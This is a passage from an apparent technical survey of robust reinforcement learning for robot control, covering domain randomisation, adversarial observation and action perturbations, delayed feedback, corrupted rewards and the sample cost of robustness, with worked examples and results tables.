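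Researchers are still working on this kind of correction in 2026. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fits 60 simulator parameters to a real humanoid, the Booster K1: friction and rotor inertia for 22 joints, plus eight values for how slowly the motors respond and eight for how much strength they lose at speed. The parameters don't include the body's inertia or centre of mass. The data come from the robot's own joint and motion sensors, so the method needs no external cameras. The fitted simulator predicted new recorded movements better than the original one, but a policy trained in it could still fail because of something outside the 60 parameters. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) deals with the motors of four-legged robots, and *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg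 Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) deals with legs whose joints are connected by linkages.

Other researchers use real data to choose what to randomise. According to Lin and Sun, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) adapts the simulator's parameters by comparing simulated and real movements. For robots that rely on cameras, researchers can also correct the simulated scene. *Zero-HLM* (2026) rebuilds real scenes inside a simulator, blends realistic images of them with the simulator's own graphics, and generates demonstrations of a humanoid moving objects. Policies trained only on this simulated data worked directly on the real robot.

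None of this has removed the manual work. *HuMI* (2026) describes the standard route for humanoids as one that "requires intricate reward shaping and domain randomization". (The paper offers a competing approach based on human demonstrations, so it has a reason to stress the effort.)

### Ranges that widen by themselves

Choosing the ranges is a large part of that effort. In *automatic domain randomisation*, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the robot, and the ranges then grow as the policy improves:

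1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw all the others as usual.
2. Run the policy and record how well it does.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it back inwards.

A team mostly from OpenAI first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions with a five-fingered robot hand. A trial ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

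| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies were almost equal in simulation, where the test used the hand-set ranges, so the simulated scores didn't predict the difference on the robot. The comparison is a little unfair to the hand-set ranges, because Akkaya and colleagues had tuned them for an earlier version of the equipment and didn't retune them. A policy trained on those ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the earlier equipment, but only 4.0 after the hand and its surroundings changed. Hand-set ranges can work well, but they may need retuning whenever the hardware changes.

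For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. After the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, and with sensors inside the cube to report the angles of its faces, the hand completed half of a standard scramble in 60% of trials and the full scramble in 20%. With cameras alone, it completed half in 20% of trials and never completed the full scramble.

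Even when the ranges are set automatically, the designer still chooses which parameters to randomise. To cover effects that nobody had modelled, Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances generated by random neural networks, similar to RARL except that these networks weren't trained. They also tested the policy with a rubber glove on the hand, with fingers tied together, and while poking the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several moves under each condition, but they didn't measure how much worse it did.

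### Adapting within half a second

A policy that treats every floor the same has to move cautiously on all of them. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses randomisation to teach a robot to recognise its conditions, in two phases of training.

In the first phase, the policy gets information that a real robot wouldn't have. The simulator supplies 17 true values, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, and a small network compresses them into eight numbers. The policy learns to walk using these eight numbers and its ordinary observations. In the second phase, another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. This is possible because a leg responds differently to a given command on ice or under a heavy load. The correct eight numbers are available in simulation, so this phase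 is ordinary supervised learning. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimates instead, which are updated ten times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared the versions in simulation over ranges slightly wider than in training, with conditions that changed about once a second.

| Controller | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
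| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| One randomised policy with no estimate of conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values directly | 56.5% |

The adaptive controller closed most of the performance gap between the cautious policy and the one with perfect information. Estimating the physical values directly worked less well. Several combinations of mass and motor strength can produce the same movement, and the policy doesn't need to distinguish between them if they all require the same response.

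Using this method, a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, crossed an oily patch with plastic on its feet in 90% of runs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, although training loads went up to only 6 kg. Each indoor test had only five trials. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the cautious randomised policy on the robot, to avoid damaging it, so the claim that the adaptive policy performs better than the cautious one rests on the simulated comparison.

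Policies with a general-purpose memory can learn something similar without a separate network. In 10,000 simulated trials of the Rubik's cube hand, the first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which settled at around four seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through, the next turn was slow again.

### When randomisation is guaranteed to work

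Memory is also central to the theory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap as the best possible return in the real world minus the return the randomised policy gets there. It assumes that the real world exactly matches one of M simulators, that the policy has a memory and the best possible average return, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. The gap then grows roughly with the square root of the task's length. If the task becomes 100 times longer, the gap grows about tenfold, so the average loss per step falls to about a tenth.

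Part of the proof uses a policy that first works out which of M simulators it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy's loss, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is at most C in every simulator. The randomised policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average loss is also at most C. No individual loss can be negative, so its loss in the one simulator that matches the real world is at most M × C, which is 50 with ten simulators and C = 5. An average-case objective can therefore give a worst-case guarantee, though the guarantee weakens as the number of simulators grows.

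The assumptions exclude some important cases. A robot arm can usually return to an earlier position, but a walker that falls and can't get up loses all its future reward, perhaps while it is still learning about the floor. Without the assumption that the robot can reach every state, Chen and colleagues (2021) construct an example where the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, which is the worst possible rate.

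With continuous ranges, there are infinitely many simulators, so the formula replaces M with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that this probability shrinks exponentially as parameters are added. If each of ten parameters has to land within the right tenth of its range, only one draw in ten billion is close enough. The designer then needs good prior knowledge to choose the ranges, whereas worst-case training doesn't depend on how often a particular simulator comes up. Peng and colleagues still succeeded with 95 parameters. This is possible because the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and many of the parameters probably have little effect on a puck.

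*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows that, for some collections of simple linear systems, no single linear controller that reacts only to the present state can keep every system stable, but a controller that also uses recent history can. In such cases, neither more training nor better-chosen probabilities for the systems would let a linear controller without memory stabilise them all.

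### Several disruptions in one training run

*RobustRLlib*, by Chen and colleagues, lists domain randomisation as a method aimed at dynamics, but robotics teams use the term more broadly. The four robot-control systems above randomised the following, sorted by entry point.

| System | Observation | Action | Dynamics | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing arm (Peng and colleagues) | Noise on every reading | Controller gains | Masses, damping, friction, table height | Time between actions |
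| Minitaur (Tan and colleagues) | Tilt-sensor bias and noise | Motor strength, battery voltage | Mass, inertia, friction, shoves | Delay, time between actions |
| Robot hand (Akkaya and colleagues) | Fixed and changing noise, camera images | Slack in the motors | Sizes, friction, gravity | Delay |
| A1 (Kumar and colleagues) | None listed | Motor strength, controller gains | Payload, friction, centre of mass, terrain | None listed |

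Three of the four trained against disruptions at all four entry points at once. This is the best evidence against the claim that robust policies handle only one kind of disruption, and it comes from policies that worked on real machines. Critics who count only algorithms described as "robust" will miss this evidence.

Success on a real robot is weaker evidence that these policies are robust in general. A robot in a laboratory faces many disruptions at once, but only at the strengths that occur there, so a successful trial doesn't show how much extra delay or sensor error the policy could tolerate. Peng and colleagues' retraining experiment also suggests that the breadth of the policy's robustness came from listing each factor separately.

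The lists of randomised parameters and their ranges are also specific to each robot. Peng and colleagues did little calibration and let masses vary from 25% to 400% of normal. Tan and colleagues had weighed the parts and wanted to avoid an overly cautious gait, so they allowed only 80% to 120%. Neither range would be a sensible default for the other robot.

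## Why do faulty observations, actions, delays and rewards need different methods?

Domain randomisation can cover a noisy sensor or a late command if the designer adds another randomised parameter. Worst-case methods are harder to extend, because the robust Bellman equation assumes that the policy has access to the current state. A faulty sensor breaks this assumption. With a delay, either the policy receives only an old state or an old command determines what happens next. False rewards instead corrupt the data from which the policy learns. A faulty motor is easier to handle because we can rewrite the fault as a change in the dynamics.

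### Observations: one action for several possible states

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the *state-adversarial MDP*, in which an adversary reports a false state ν(s) to the policy when the environment is in state s. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of states close to s, such as all tilt angles within two degrees of the true one. The policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment moves on from the true state s, and its dynamics don't change.

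Suppose a robot stands on the left or right side of a room and earns 1 for naming its side. Its only sensor reads "left" or "right", and an adversary may flip the reading. If the robot always repeats the reading, the adversary flips it every time and the robot earns 0. If the robot always names the opposite side, the adversary leaves the readings alone and the robot again earns 0. A robot that ignores the sensor and tosses a coin earns 0.5 on average.

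In an ordinary MDP, there is always a fixed rule at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is no longer true when an adversary controls the observations. They also prove that there may be no optimal policy without memory, in the usual sense of a policy that is best in every state at once. The room shows why. Let p be the probability that the robot says "left" after reading "left", and q the probability that it says "left" after reading "right". On the left side, the adversary chooses whichever reading gives the lower chance of a correct answer, so the robot earns min(p, q). On the right side it earns 1 − max(p, q). The two add up to

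1 − |p − q|

so no policy can earn more than 1 from the two sides together. Always saying "left" earns 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while the coin toss earns 0.5 on each. Neither policy is better on both sides, so the designer has to decide how much each side matters.

With false readings, the policy chooses an action based on the reading, and several states can produce the same reading. An action that helps in one of those states may do harm in another. This conflict doesn't arise in the robust Bellman equation, because there the policy can choose an action for each state separately.

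Evaluating a policy that has already been fixed is still easy. Its worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Repeated substitution converges to the answer, as it did for the robust MDP. As in a robust MDP, the adversary of a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions here are the false readings and its reward is −r, so any standard learning algorithm can search for the most harmful readings. The search doesn't need access to the inside of the policy's network.

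If we fix the adversary instead, the policy faces a harder problem, a *partially observable MDP*, where the current reading isn't enough to determine the robot's state, so remembering past readings helps. Suppose the robot stays on one side of the room and the adversary flips each reading with probability 0.3. A single reading is right 70% of the time, while the majority of three readings is right 78% of the time.

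False readings differ mathematically from the pushes that Pinto and colleagues used in RARL. Once the adversary's policy is fixed, its pushes are part of the dynamics, so a policy that sees the true state can respond optimally without memory.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrate the value of memory on a small grid with one target and several traps. The adversary could shift the reported position by one square. The policy was an exact table, so no neural network was to blame for its mistakes. It reached the target easily when the readings were true, but the trained adversary steered it into a trap again and again. A policy with eight internal memory states earned a nearly perfect score against the same adversary. (That adversary was fixed, so the result doesn't tell us how the policy would do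 against one that adapted to it.)

### Making the policy less sensitive to its inputs

In the room, the loss from false readings depends on |p − q|, the amount by which the policy's behaviour changes with the reading. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version. The most that a policy can lose to false readings is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted false reading can cause in its action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. The constant is

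2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (largest possible reward)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800 times the largest reward. But the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the theorem's bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. The theorem gives a reason to try smooth policies, but its bound is too loose to certify one.

The resulting method adds a penalty to an ordinary learning algorithm. With PPO as the base algorithm, one update runs as follows.

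1. Run the policy and collect the states that it visits.
2. For each state s, search B(s) for the false reading that changes the policy's average action the most.
3. Add the squared size of that change, multiplied by a weight κ, to PPO's usual loss, and update the network.

The search in step 2 can use noisy gradient steps, or a technique that computes an upper bound on the change over all of B(s). The penalty includes neither the reward nor the dynamics, so it discourages every sharp change in behaviour, including the useful ones. In the room, a large enough κ would make the robot ignore its sensor and earn 0.5 even when every reading is true.

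On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in each observation, PPO earned a reward of 5,271 undisturbed and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it earned 6,624 undisturbed and 6,074 under attack. The gain on Hopper was smaller, from 733 to 1,403 under attack. A simpler approach, training PPO on attacked observations half the time, failed badly on Humanoid, where the policy earned only 234 even with no attack.

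Small changes to images can be just as damaging. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of its range lowered a standard policy's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. A policy trained with an equivalent penalty still scored 21 under the same attack.

### Training against false readings

A policy's score under attack is only an upper limit on its true worst-case score, because somebody may find a stronger attack. After ordinary PPO training, Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scored 5,687 undisturbed and 5,261 when Zhang and colleagues (2021) added random noise to its observations. The strongest earlier attack, with errors no larger than the noise, reduced the score to 268. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, which trains a network to choose the false readings, reduced it to −872, and the robot ran backwards. With the smoothness penalty, Ant's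 score fell from 3,412 under the earlier attack to 2,511 under the learned one.

The policy can also be trained against the same learned adversary. In ATLA (*alternating training with learned adversaries*), the policy and the adversary take turns learning, as in RARL, but the adversary supplies false readings instead of pushes. Because the policy faces a partially observable problem, Zhang and colleagues also gave it an LSTM for memory. They trained 21 policies for each method, attacked them all with hundreds of adversaries, and reported results for the one with median robustness.

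| Training method | Ant, undisturbed | Ant, worst attack | HalfCheetah, undisturbed | HalfCheetah, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and the penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

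Memory was almost useless unless the policy had also trained against false readings. The penalty alone protected both robots fairly well but reduced HalfCheetah's undisturbed return by about half. Combining all three gave the best protection and reduced that return much less. Zhang and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two weaknesses. A neural network's output may change wildly after a tiny change in its input, which the penalty corrects. The policy may also rely too heavily on a reading that could be wrong, as the table-based policy did on the grid, and correcting that requires training against an adversary.

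According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier methods that trained two networks in turn needed twice as many training steps and worked only with on-policy algorithms, which can't reuse old data.

The strength of the attack is also hard to choose. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot can recover on open ground even when an adversary corrupts almost everything it observes, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible, however long the robot trains. Their method therefore varies the attack's strength from state to state, so that the robot can always achieve the worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between that and the undisturbed return. If those returns are 100 and 200 and the share is 0.3,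 the attack must leave a return of at least 130 possible.

Schott and colleagues apply this idea to both observations and dynamics. They expect attacks on observations to teach the policy to filter its inputs, and attacks on dynamics to teach it to keep away from the edge of the bridge. There is no obvious reason why a policy that is good at one would be good at the other.

### Actions: a robust MDP in disguise

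In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study two ways a command can go wrong. In their *probabilistic* model, an adversary's action ā replaces the policy's action a with probability α. In their *noisy* model, the robot always executes a blend of the two, (1 − α)a + αā. They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the pull of extra weight. The noisy model also covers the weak motor that delivers 85% of the commanded torque, with α = 0.15 and ā = 0.

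We can turn the probabilistic model into a change in the dynamics. The robot executes a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α, so the chance of reaching s′ after the policy chooses a is

P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, ā)

The reward becomes the same kind of mixture. The policy still sees the true state, and each way of choosing ā gives one possible environment, so this is a robust MDP. Tessler and colleagues show that its uncertainty set is rectangular, which makes it solvable by the usual methods. The Bellman equation becomes

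V(s) = max over a of (1 − α) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] + min over ā of α [ r(s, ā) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, ā) V(s′) ]

The second half doesn't contain the policy's action, *a*, so the adversary's best choice is the same whatever the policy does. The policy therefore gains nothing by being unpredictable, and a fixed rule is enough.

The formula also shows that the protection is narrow, because every environment in the set is a mixture of outcomes that the robot's own actions can produce in the *nominal* environment. The robot with a fast and a slow gait has nominal fall probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 per step. If these are its only two actions, every mixture has a fall probability between 0.04 and 0.05, whatever the value of α, so the set doesn't include the slippery floor, where the robot falls with probability 0.10 with the fast gait. A robot with finer control over its motors has more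 actions, so its set is wider. But if no motor command makes its foot slide on a dry floor, training against bad commands won't include a slide.

In the noisy model, the outcome depends on the two actions jointly, and randomness becomes useful again. Suppose a robot can swerve by any amount from −1 (left) to 1 (right), earns a reward equal to the distance it swerves in either direction, and faces an adversary with α = 0.1. If it always swerves fully right, the adversary steers left, and the robot earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it tosses a coin to choose between fully left and fully right, and the adversary can't see the result, the adversary's steering helps as often as it hurts, and the robot earns 0.9 on average.

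Tessler and colleagues trained a policy network and an adversary network together, using DDPG. They chose the settings on Hopper, then applied them to other simulated robots. After training, they removed the adversary and changed the robots' masses to values not used in training. In most tasks, both models did better than plain DDPG, even when the robots were unchanged. Extra mass is a favourable test for this method because a heavier robot behaves much like one whose motors are pushing the wrong way.

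On the inverted pendulum, the policy from the probabilistic model did worse than plain DDPG. The researchers suggest that settings chosen on Hopper made the adversary too strong for this task. They present having to choose only α, instead of a list of possible environments, as a major advantage for the designer, but acknowledge that the approach "is unable to handle any kind of worst-case perturbations".

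Practice with bad commands didn't account for all of the benefit. When Tessler and colleagues kept the adversary in the training objective but didn't let it interfere with the robot during data collection, the noisy model kept most of its advantage. The probabilistic model needed the adversary in both the objective and data collection.

### Why a smooth policy can still choose fragile actions

A policy needs different properties to withstand faulty observations and faulty actions. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, point out that a policy can resist false readings by being insensitive to small changes in its input. This insensitivity doesn't help with action errors, because they arise after the network has chosen an action. The policy has to choose actions that still work when the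 motors carry them out badly. For example, a walking policy that is unaffected by small sensor errors could still place the robot's foot at the very edge of a step every time, where one weak motor is enough to make the robot fall.

Ayabe and colleagues tested policies trained by *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. They altered the joint torques of simulated legged robots, at random or by searching for the most harmful change. The offline policies were more vulnerable than policies that had learned by acting. Adding recordings with altered actions to the training data did not significantly help. Ayabe and colleagues argue that such data would need to contain actions already adapted to the fault, which are rarely available. Offline methods also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which leaves it little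 freedom to find safer actions.

A more recent method does without the adversary network. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add an error δ of limited size to every action. They train an additional value network, Q_adv, towards the target

r + γ · min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

The minimum represents the adversary, so Q_adv estimates the return under the worst sequence of errors. The policy maximises a weighted average of this estimate and the ordinary one. In the version built on TD3, a refinement of DDPG, the two goals sometimes require opposite changes to the network's weights, so the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update.

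Adding this to PPO on Hopper raised the return under the strongest attack to 2,575, compared with 1,852 for the best alternative. It also raised the undisturbed return. On Walker2d, the returns under the strongest attack were 1,936 and 1,415, but the standard errors were 381 and 356, so the difference could be due to chance.

Nie and colleagues also tested the two 2019 models, and their results conflict with the earlier ones. On undisturbed HalfCheetah, the better of the two models earned 1,461, while plain TD3 earned 9,745 and the new method 12,088. Tessler and colleagues had compared their models with DDPG, which may explain part of the disagreement, and Nie and colleagues had a competing method to promote. Still, a score 85% below TD3's suggests that the gains reported in 2019 without disturbances depend heavily on the set-up.

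### Delays: the missing commands

A late reading can accurately show where the robot was, but the policy lacks a record of what has happened since.

Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and should stop at position 2. At each step, a command moves it by −1, 0 or 1, but its position reading is two steps old. Suppose also that the policy uses only this reading, and commands +1 below 2, 0 at 2 and −1 above 2. The cart reaches 2 after two steps, but the reading is still 0, so the cart continues to 4. It then goes back past 2 to 0, and swings between 0 and 4 forever. If the policy adds its last two commands to the old reading, it gets the cart's exact position and stops the cart at 2.

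The general remedy is the same. With a delay of Δ steps, the policy receives an *augmented state* made up of the latest available reading and all the commands since:

( s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1} )

Adding the past commands to the observation restores the Markov property. Without them, the same reading can require different actions at different times, and neither a wider uncertainty set nor a smoother policy supplies the missing information.

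In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) tested SAC, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. On their simplest task, with commands taking effect just one step late, SAC did hardly better than chance when it saw only the readings. It learned the task once its input also included the past command.

The drawback is that the number of states grows rapidly with the delay. With three possible commands, a delay of five steps multiplies it by 3⁵ = 243, and a delay of 20 steps multiplies it by about 3.5 billion. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) measured the effect on Hopper. The robot's commands are continuous, but the policy's input still grows with the delay. Without delay, SAC averaged 2,435 over training.

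| Delay in steps | SAC, delay ignored | SAC, past commands added | Method of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 2,231 | 2,510 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,003 | 2,375 |
| 20 | 28 | 299 | 1,819 |

Adding the commands almost solves the problem at five steps and hardly helps at 20. These are averages over one million training steps, so a policy with a low average may have learned slowly rather than been unable to learn.

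The method in the last column uses the fact that many augmented states are equivalent. If the cart's old reading is 0, the commands (+1, 0) and (0, +1) both put it at position 1, so the policy can treat them alike. When the dynamics have no randomness, merging all such cases leaves no more states than the task had without the delay. Lee and colleagues avoid searching for these cases by lining up the recorded readings and commands as if there had been no delay, training a policy on them, and then training the delayed policy to match it. The theory behind this shortcut also assumes no randomness. With a delay of ten steps and motor noise equal to 10% of the largest command, the Hopper policy kept only 68% of its noise-free return, while a competing method for delays kept 84%.

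Other researchers compress the record instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes networks that learn a short summary of past readings and commands, so the policy doesn't have to store them all. An LSTM can do this too, which may be another reason memory helps policies transfer to real robots.

Real delays also vary. Ramstedt and colleagues recorded messages sent over WiFi between a computer and a flying robot, and some took as long as a second to arrive. Newer messages nearly always overtake one that late and make it useless, so the agent can discard it and keep a fairly short list of commands. The researchers also add the current delays to the policy's input so that it can account for which commands the robot has already carried out.

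Their algorithm, DCAC, also uses the delay to learn faster. Stored experience comes from older versions of the policy, so several consecutive recorded steps are normally a poor guide to what the current policy would achieve. But with a total delay of five steps, a new command can't affect the next few readings, so DCAC can replace the recorded commands in that window with the ones the current policy would choose. The recorded readings and rewards remain valid. In simulated tests with the WiFi delays, DCAC clearly outperformed SAC with the same augmented state, although no method managed to control Ant.

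A simpler option is to treat every delay as the longest one, so that methods for constant delays work unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) takes this approach. The policy receives readings in the order the environment produced them. If the third reading arrives before the second, the agent keeps using the first, so it gives up some fresh information.

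### Rewards: damage during learning

Since false rewards can do harm only while a policy is still learning, protection against them belongs in the learning algorithm.

Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose the true reward r is 0 or 1, and a faulty detector flips it with a known probability e. The average observed reward is then

(1 − e) r + e (1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e) r

Solving for r gives the correction:

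corrected reward = (observed reward − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.33 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.33. A true reward of 1 is observed as 1 in 80% of cases and as 0 in 20%, so its corrected average is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. A true reward of 0 averages to 0 in the same way.

This correction is unnecessary when e is below one half and the same everywhere, and the task never ends. The flips then shrink all reward differences by the same factor and add the same constant to every step, so the best policy doesn't change.

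The constant matters when the robot can end the task. Suppose it earns 1 for going through a door, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. With e = 0.2, wandering around the room appears to earn 0.2 per step on average, or a discounted total of 20 with γ = 0.99, while going through the door appears to earn only 0.8. A learner that uses these rewards without correcting them will avoid the door. After the correction, wandering averages 0 per step and going through the door averages 1.

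Errors can also vary from place to place. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it crosses a room without a collision, and it succeeds 70% of the time on a carpeted route and 60% of the time on a tiled one. If the detector's error rate is 0.4 on carpet and 0.1 on tiles, the observed averages are 0.54 and 0.58, so the tiled route looks better even though it is worse. The correction restores the right order only if the designer knows both error rates, because applying a single average rate to both routes would leave the tiled route ahead.

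The correction also makes the rewards noisier. Their variance is e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², which is 0.44 when e = 0.2 and 6 when e = 0.4, so e = 0.4 requires about 13 times as many samples for the same precision. At e = 0.5 the observed reward carries no information, and the formula divides by zero.

None of this helps when the errors are deliberate or systematic. Zhang and colleagues (2021) mention research on attackers who alter rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose, much as false data can corrupt an image classifier. To keep the robot in the room, an attacker would only have to erase the reward at the door. That might be one reward in a thousand, so the measured error rate would be 0.001. The correction would then change each observed 0 to about −0.001, and going through the door would still earn the robot no more than staying in the room.

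## Why do most methods aim at a single kind of disruption?

*RobustRLlib*, by Chen and colleagues, lists 15 versions of robust methods and gives each a single "target shift", the disruption its designers meant it to handle. Nine versions target the dynamics, four target observations and two target the task. None targets actions, rewards or timing.

Three of the four observation entries are versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its readings, and both task entries are versions of RSC. Counting each method once leaves twelve, nine of them aimed at dynamics. Each method also gets only one label, which makes some look narrower than they are. Domain randomisation, for example, counts only as a dynamics method. RAMU, a method for robots with safety limits, appears under dynamics in their table and under rewards and costs in their literature review. The review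 also cites methods that the library leaves out, for faulty actions and for delays.

Wibowo and colleagues looked at what studies test rather than what methods target. They sorted 11 published studies by which of five parts of the interaction changed: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, or the *policy implementation* (for example, running the network with rounded numbers). Seven studies changed one part and four changed two. The starting state and the dynamics each changed in seven studies, and the reward changed in one. No study changed the observations or the policy implementation. The count for observations is zero partly because Wibowo and colleagues treat a new background colour as a different starting state. They chose the studies to illustrate their taxonomy and say that the selection is not a systematic review.

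Both lists are small and hand-picked, but in both, methods usually have one declared target and studies usually test one or two changes. Neither paper includes a survey of researchers' reasons for these choices, so the evidence for any explanation is indirect. A proof or an experiment can show that an obstacle exists, but not that it led researchers to narrow their methods.

### Keeping the problem solvable

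The most rigorous explanation comes from the theory of robust MDPs. Theorists restrict the uncertainty set because the general problem is NP-hard. Chi and colleagues write that researchers treat each state and action separately to keep the problem tractable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason. (The two papers share three authors.)

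A solvable problem can still include more than one kind of disruption. Shi and colleagues note that adding uncertain rewards to their framework would be "straightforward", and they leave them out for simplicity. Suppose the true reward for action a in state s could be lower than the nominal one by up to b(s, a). The robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

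The adversary picks the lowest reward and the worst dynamics independently, so the equation is no harder to solve. The same equation covers faulty actions, since we can rewrite them as changed dynamics. Tractability helps explain why methods treat observation errors separately, but it doesn't explain why a paper on uncertain dynamics leaves out uncertain rewards.

It also explains little about methods such as RARL, whose designers gave up the guarantee but still built an adversary that could disrupt only one part of the system.

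A better reason may be that disruptions enter at different points and so call for different techniques. False readings can call for memory and random actions, and delays call for a record of past commands, while a robust MDP with separate uncertainty for each state and action needs none of these. Schott and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with their reward-preserving attacks, which they designed for both observations and dynamics. A false observation reaches the policy before it acts, so the estimated damage depends on the state and the strength of the attack. An attack on the dynamics comes after the action and can exploit it, so the estimate has to include the action too. Schott and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for each case but tested only the one for observations, leaving dynamics to future work.

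Because of these mathematical differences, covering several entry points for disruption takes extra work, but robotics teams have done it using domain randomisation and memory.

### The sample cost of robustness

A wider uncertainty set might also require more data. Shi and colleagues study this question for a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the nominal dynamics from them, and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. The *sample complexity* is the total number of samples it needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible.

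With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the cost of ordinary reinforcement learning grows as

S × A / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

Shi and colleagues prove that with a total variation set of radius σ, the cost grows as

S × A / ( (1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε² )

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they give only orders of magnitude. The second is never larger than the first. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs about ten times fewer samples.

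The adversary can send the robot to the worst state with probability σ at every step, whatever the robot does. A good position therefore keeps its advantage for only about 1/σ = 10 steps, compared with 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in the ordinary problem. Because good and bad states differ less in value, small errors in the estimated dynamics matter less.

The result changes with the distance measure. The chi-squared divergence adds up squared *relative* changes in probability:

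Σ P⁰(s′) × ( 1 − P(s′) / P⁰(s′) )²

If a robot falls with nominal probability p and otherwise stays upright, a chi-squared radius of σ lets the adversary raise p to p + √(σp(1 − p)). With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, the worst case is about 0.033, more than 30 times the nominal value. If the learner draws 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that none includes a fall, and then the estimates of p and the worst case are both zero. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the same samples would give an estimated worst case of 0.1, close to the true value of 0.101. Rare events strongly affect the worst case in chi-squared sets, and measuring them takes many samples. Shi and colleagues prove that, at a radius of about 1, robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 when γ = 0.99.

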